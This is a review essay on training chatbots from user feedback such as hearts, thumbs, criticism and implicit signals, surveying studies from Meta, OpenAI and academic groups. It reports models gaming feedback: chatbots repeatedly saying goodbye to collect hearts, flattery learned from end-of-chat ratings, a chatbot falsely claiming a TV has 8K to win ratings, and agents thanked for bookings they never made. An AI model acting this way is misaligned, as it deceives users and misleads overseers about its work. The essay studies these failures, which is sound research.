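The first column of results comes from an A/B test with at least a million prompts per chatbot. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert raters' preferences. Since such scores have no natural zero, the size of the percentage drop means little, but the score clearly fell. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to about 280 more per million messages.

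The chatbots had learned to end conversations. Users often left a heart as they said goodbye, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who had typed gibberish. It produced more of what the company was measuring, but its conversations were hard to describe as better.

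Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier chatbots that Meta hadn't trained to collect hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in A/B tests. It could predict which chatbots would get more hearts because they hadn't learned to exploit its mistakes. Han and colleagues also found that it sometimes penalised justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

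### CharacterFlywheel

Another team at Meta reached a more cautious conclusion about thumbs. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from trained raters, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether they would leave a heart, a thumb or written feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

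In a small study, the predictions for thumbs up and for continuing correlated strongly with the raters' reward and gave similar results when comparing versions. Nie and colleagues still judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because they had found four biases:

| Bias | What users do | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Skip the early clarifying question and rate the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
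| Ending bias | Give a thumbs up at the end, among thanks and good wishes | To reward flattery |
| Uneven ratios | Rate some uses, such as romantic role play, more or less positively than others, such as making images | To recognise the use instead of judging the reply |
| Confounding context | Carry over their mood from earlier in the conversation | To score the earlier messages instead of the latest reply |

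The first bias would affect the tenant in the earlier example. A chatbot might ask whether the lease has a break clause, receive no rating, and then write a good email that earns a thumbs up. The reward model would learn to score the email highly but not the question, even though the email may have been good only because of the question. At Cursor, the reward instead encouraged too many questions, so no single correction would suit every product.

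The biases from the kind of conversation and the user's earlier mood matter less when a developer compares several replies to the same message, because both are the same for every reply and don't affect the ranking. But a reward model that has mostly learned to recognise them won't be much help in judging which reply is better. The biases from questions and flattery do affect the ranking, since replies differ in both.

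Meta therefore uses the models that predict thumbs and continued chatting only in rejection sampling. For each user message, a model generates several replies, reward models score them, and the best reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The predictions of thumbs and continued chatting serve as additional scores in this ranking.

This limits the damage because the reward can only select from what the model already writes. Suppose 1% of replies contain a flattering farewell and the ranking always picks one if it's available. Choosing the best of eight raises the share to at most 7.7% ($1 - 0.99^8$). But repeated rounds can push it much further. Han and colleagues also selected the best of four replies, but they kept updating the model over about 10,000 steps.

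According to Nie and colleagues' reward model, version 12 beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In an A/B test, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. They concluded that they had trained too hard against an unreliable reward and recommended keeping the win rate below 65%. Their own results don't support that exact limit, because versions 11 and 14 had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1% on users' prompts and both increased engagement. The gap between the two groups of prompts may be a better warning sign, though the evidence for it is a single failure.

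### Gaps in the companies' accounts

Companies choose which projects to describe, so we can't tell from these cases how often training on user feedback succeeds or fails. Outsiders also can't repeat the work, because the conversations are private. The summaries also need checking. Nie and colleagues state that seven of eight publicly released versions increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement (how regularly people used the product and how much they used it when they did), but their detailed results show increases in both for only six.

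The choice of outcome is a more serious problem. Meta measured engagement over seven days, and Han and colleagues counted hearts. Neither metric can show whether users were better off, and a model that made people dependent on it might do very well on both. Cursor measures whether edits survive, which is closer to usefulness but still misses code that fails months later.

It is also hard to attribute a change to user feedback without a comparison like the one Han and colleagues ran. Nie and colleagues found that their chatbot used more emojis during training because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Developers often blame the reward model when a chatbot overuses emojis, but the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 even when the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model. Researchers can make more of these comparisons with public chat logs, though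 without a live product to test the results on.

### Noise, bias and the volume of feedback

Companies are attracted to user feedback partly because there is so much of it. Whether volume helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose users' ratings of a reply overstate its quality by $b$ on average, and individual ratings vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ independent ratings is

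$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More ratings shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If $b$ is half a star and $\sigma$ is one star, four ratings give a typical error of 0.71 stars, and ten thousand give 0.50. A bias that raises all ratings equally is harmless, because training depends on differences between replies. But if a bias towards certain replies, such as flattering ones, is strong enough to put a worse reply ahead, more ratings make that mistake more certain, as extra votes did for the legal questions that contained a trap.

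Nie and colleagues provide evidence that a large volume of labels does deal with random noise. Three raters judged each comparison, and the researchers trained some reward models on unanimous labels and others on one randomly chosen label per comparison. On test comparisons where all three raters agreed, the first group reached 70.9% accuracy and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for an untrained baseline. Errors in single labels had largely averaged out during training. The test left out contested comparisons, so it doesn't show whose preferences the models learned on those.

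Random noise alone probably doesn't explain why star ratings failed to improve eBay's translations. In the simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, translation systems improved even when ratings were five times as noisy as crowdworkers'. Those systems learned from ratings of their own translations instead of an old log, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many eBay customers weren't rating the translation. If so, collecting more of these ratings would mostly have given eBay more information about its products and deliveries.

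Bias can also come from who responds. Suppose 80% of users prefer a plain reply and 2% of them vote, while 20% prefer a flattering reply and 20% of them vote. Out of every 1,000 users, 16 will vote for the plain reply and 40 for the flattering one. The minority supplies 71% of the votes, and this share will be the same with a million users. Nobody can detect this bias from the votes alone, because users who don't vote leave no record of what they prefer.

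Users may sincerely like something that harms them, which is harder to correct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their view of reality, had a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall. This pattern was consistent across subjects. The ratings may accurately record what people felt at the time, but a user who has come to believe something false can't report that as a fault.

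A developer needs information from outside the ratings to correct a bias in them. OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. OpenAI used its own measure of sycophancy for both training and reporting, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

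OpenAI continued to learn from users with GPT-5, which launched with a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer a message. The router learns from signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Because it can only choose among existing models, it has far fewer ways to exploit biases in user feedback than a model that learns to write responses that earn a thumbs up.

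## Experiments with users' reactions as the training signal

Researchers can use public chat logs or simulated users to train the same model with and without users' reactions. In a simulation, they also know whether each attempt really succeeded.

### Criticism in chat logs

People often tell a chatbot what was wrong with its last reply. A tenant might answer a draft email with "shorter, please" or "that's the wrong notice period". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 public conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, nearly all of it critical. Praise was rare and hard to trust, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request to encourage it to continue.

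To test whether criticism is useful for training, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite replies that users had criticised. It either saw the criticism or worked from the original question alone. Two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, then learned to give the rewritten replies to the original questions. GPT-4 graded them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. These are the results for 20,000 conversations from WildChat, a log of people using GPT models for everyday tasks:

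| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised replies, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random replies, rewritten from the question alone | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten from the question alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
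| Criticised replies, rewritten using the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a better model. Using the criticism raised Mistral's and Vicuna's MT-Bench scores but lowered their WildBench scores, Mistral's by 20 points. With conversations from a second log, LMSYS, it again lowered both WildBench scores and raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

Part of the problem may be that the trained model is given only the original question, not the criticism that followed. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model learns to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks about pasta. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this example and reports that an AI model judged that only 47.9% of critical messages from real chats would apply to everyone who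 asked the same question. GPT-4o-mini, which found the criticism, was also unreliable. On the hand-labelled conversations, it correctly distinguished praise, criticism and neither only 55% of the time.

### Whether AI judges miss the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that criticism does help and that AI judges fail to detect the improvement. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and had an AI model insert four kinds of error, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety detail. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of the fault. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 critical messages from real chats, keeping only criticism that would apply to everyone.

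An AI judge that had read the criticism decided whether each revision fixed the problem. In a separate test, the judge saw only the question and chose between the two revisions. The last column covers the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem:

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
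| Planted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real criticism, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real criticism, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could recognise the planted errors when the answers differed in little else, choosing the original over the faulty version at least 96% of the time. Comparing two separate revisions was harder because they differed in many other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have influenced its choices.

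The results for planted errors are convincing, because human checks agreed well with the AI's "fixed" verdicts (a kappa of 0.81). For real criticism the kappa was only 0.24. Those verdicts also measure whether a revision did what the user asked, and a model that has read the request will naturally do that more often. If some of the supposed fixes weren't improvements, the judge may have been right to prefer the other answer. Ties also count as mistakes in the last column.

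This explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. It fits their direct comparison of rewritten replies, where the rate at which a reward model preferred the version that used the criticism rose from 19% when it was given only the question to 48% when it was also given the criticism. It fits the training results less well. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so it would have to have missed the benefit on WildBench but not on MT-Bench. In the tests with planted errors, the judge also missed fixes mainly when the model was nearly as capable as the judge, and Vicuna and Mistral were far weaker than GPT-4. Finally, Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model. They showed that criticism helps a model repair an existing answer, which doesn't guarantee better answers to new questions.

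### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A third group did train models on users' follow-up messages. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model finds each word of a reply before and after it reads the user's next message. For the $i$-th word (strictly, a token, which can be part of a word) of reply $y$ to conversation $x$, followed by message $o$, the training signal is

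$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. After reading the complaint, the model finds the extra words less likely, so training discourages those words but not the "YES". Nobody has to classify the message as praise or criticism.

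Training four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations raised their scores on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, by 0.9 to 8.2 points. Scores on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions, rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. One model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. The IFEval gains can't come from a biased AI judge, but they are small. The larger AlpacaEval gains show that AI judges don't always miss the benefit of user feedback.

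A direct test would train three models: one on replies rewritten using the users' own criticism, one on replies rewritten without it, and one on replies rewritten using criticism from unrelated conversations. Programs would grade the models' answers to new questions that have checkable answers. For other questions, the people who asked them would choose between the replies without knowing which model wrote each one. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, the first model should win with both the programs and the people, even where an AI judge finds no difference. If it doesn't, the criticism is too noisy or too personal to improve a model for everyone. Running the test with and without the pasta type of criticism would show whether the problem is that the criticism is too noisy or that it is too personal.

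### Training every night on customers' reactions

In a product, each new version of a model affects the reactions that the next version learns from. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this over 127 runs lasting from a few days to a year. In most of them, a very small model (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters) attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated customer reacted to each attempt. A judge chose which attempts the model would train on that night. In one experiment with five kinds of judge, the average scores on new shopping tasks after 14 days were:

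| Who chose the lessons | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The customer's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after reading the customer's words | 23.1 |

The models that judged themselves had reached 45 to 55 after a week before declining. Kongsilp therefore built a separate model to evaluate customers' reactions. One version scored politeness as approval, giving full marks when a customer whose purchase had failed said "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. Three of five runs learned from such failures on the first night and scored 0 to 3 from then on.

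The next version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8% in the previous version. After 14 days, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were real successes. The model was learning from only about two attempts a day, but nobody has shown that this caused the decline.

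Across 97 of the 14-day runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. Excluding the runs judged by the true outcome also weakens the correlation to −0.61. The first night gives better evidence, because all runs start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used the separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those had final scores of 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

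These results come from one author, Kongsilp, who used tiny models and simulated customers and designed the shopping customer. The models also learned a narrow skill, since untrained models completed a purchase on only 19% of test tasks and well-trained ones on 99%, but training hardly improved their choice of products. A few bad lessons may do less harm to a large model that is learning something subtler.

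### Thanks for work the user can't check

The customers in the shopping experiment knew whether their purchase was right. In another experiment, based on the benchmark τ²-bench, the model worked as a customer-service agent for an airline and a shop. The customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, could read the conversation but could not see the database in which the agent was supposed to make the changes. The improved reader accepted 444 conversations as lessons, but in 80% of them the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger model tested, which has 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4%.

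Training on true outcomes also lowered the model's overall score, to 13%, apparently because most successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other work. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. On airline tasks alone, the model scored clearly higher after training on true outcomes (35%) than after training on reactions (2%).

The reader had understood the customers correctly, and they really were grateful. A reaction can contain only what the user knows. In symbols, if $S$ is what the user saw, $Y$ is the true outcome and $R$ is the reaction, then

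$$P(R \mid S, Y) = P(R \mid S)$$

If customers can't tell a flight the agent cancelled from one it only claimed to have cancelled, they will, on average, thank the agent equally for both. Interpreting their reactions more accurately or adding a million more customers would not show which flights were actually cancelled.

Approval can even be a sign of failure. In conversations recorded before training, the reader found approval after 50% of completed shop tasks and 6% of failed ones, but after 6% of completed airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. If a quarter of both shop and airline tasks succeed, approval raises the probability of success to 74% for a shop task and lowers it to 6% for an airline task. These figures are based on only 34 approvals. A plausible explanation is that some airline requests should be refused, and customers seldom say thanks when refused.

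### Asking after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for feedback later, when the user knows more. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated outcomes. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and then the user rates the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the available models has 8K. Buying a suitable television at the best price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the customer expects the purchase to be worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0. Immediate ratings therefore reward the lie. After the television arrives, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0.

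To remove this incentive, the simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, but it doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. In simulations with Llama 2 7B, training on immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true value of −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback produced a rating of 0.41 and a true value of 0.18. The true value was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

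Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given straight after the chat, the kind a company would normally collect, were nearly the same for a chatbot that misled people and one that helped them. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters. However, an AI model supplied all the training feedback, and the participants made pretend purchases after reading prepared replies.

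The simulation also had access to a table of every product's correct features. Nobody has such a table for most advice. If the simulator shared the chatbot's mistaken belief about tenancy law, it would show the tenant getting the deposit back, and the bad advice would earn a good rating. Kongsilp suggests learning from real outcomes such as returned goods or cancelled bookings, which avoid this problem but arrive late.

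### Correcting likes with a few clean labels

Most users neither explain what was wrong nor come back to report an outcome, but their behaviour may still be informative. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot replies. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Clicks and copies are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that they include no definite negatives. For example, a tenant who doesn't copy a reply may have disliked it, or may have needed only one date from it. The paper also points out that some replies attract more reactions than others regardless of quality.

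Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, propose correcting noisy likes with a small set of trusted labels. They assume that each reply $x$ is truly good or bad and that two kinds of error occur. A good reply goes without a like with probability $\mu(x)$, and a bad one receives a like with probability $\nu(x)$. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the reply is good, the chance of a like is

$$P(\text{like} \mid x) = (1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x))\,p(x) + \nu(x)$$

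The likes reveal only the left-hand side, which is one number, while the right-hand side has three unknowns. Suppose half of all replies of a certain kind receive likes. Perhaps 80% of them are good and users fail to like 37.5% of the good ones. Or perhaps only 20% are good and users like 37.5% of the bad ones. Both give exactly 50%, so more likes can't settle the question, but a few trusted labels can. The method works as follows:

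1. Obtain trusted labels for a small share of replies, for instance from experts.
2. Train a small network to guess $\mu$ and $\nu$ for every other reply from its text.
3. Use the guesses to turn each noisy label $r$ (1 for a like, 0 for none) into an estimate of the true one, $\hat r = (r - \nu)/(1 - \mu - \nu)$.
4. Match these estimates with the trusted labels of similar replies, and adjust the network until they agree as closely as possible. The matching uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to pair up two sets of points.
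5. Train the reward model with a loss that corrects for the estimated error rates.

If $\ell_1$ is the usual loss for a good reply and $\ell_0$ the loss for a bad one, the corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_{\text{like}} = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_{\text{no like}} = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.1$, the loss for a like is $1.5\,\ell_1 - 0.5\,\ell_0$ and the loss for a missing like is about $1.17\,\ell_0 - 0.17\,\ell_1$. A good reply receives a like 70% of the time, so its average loss is exactly $\ell_1$. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips uses the same idea, but here there are two error rates, and both can vary from reply to reply.

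Pan and colleagues tested it on three public datasets, using 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and adding errors to the rest. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than predicting the average every time.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
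| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all replies | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The comparison with a single error rate shows that estimating separate rates matters. Chatbots trained with the corrected reward model also improved. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score rose from 0.665 to 0.794, with an AI judge deciding which answers were safe.

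None of the datasets contained real likes. The researchers converted ratings into good and bad labels and flipped some of them by a rule, so the trusted labels came from the same source as the noisy ones. Real likes are also much rarer than the simulated ones. If users gave a heart to 0.2% of good messages and 0.05% of bad ones, which is roughly as rare as at Meta, $1 - \mu - \nu$ would be 0.0015. Each heart would then count more than 600 times as much as an ordinary label, so a few accidental hearts could dominate the training.

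The method also requires $\mu + \nu$ to be below 1, meaning that good replies are more likely to be liked than bad ones. The airline customers did not meet this condition. They withheld approval after 94% of successes and gave it after 30% of failures, so $\mu + \nu$ was 1.24.

The correction also depends on who supplies the trusted labels. Pan and colleagues describe two suitable replies, one practical and one comforting, and treat a preference for the comforting one as noise because the "true preference" favours practical help. If the experts share that view, the correction will treat a real difference in taste as an error, as the Dawid–Skene method does. Trusted labels are safer for facts that users couldn't check, such as whether the agent cancelled the flight.
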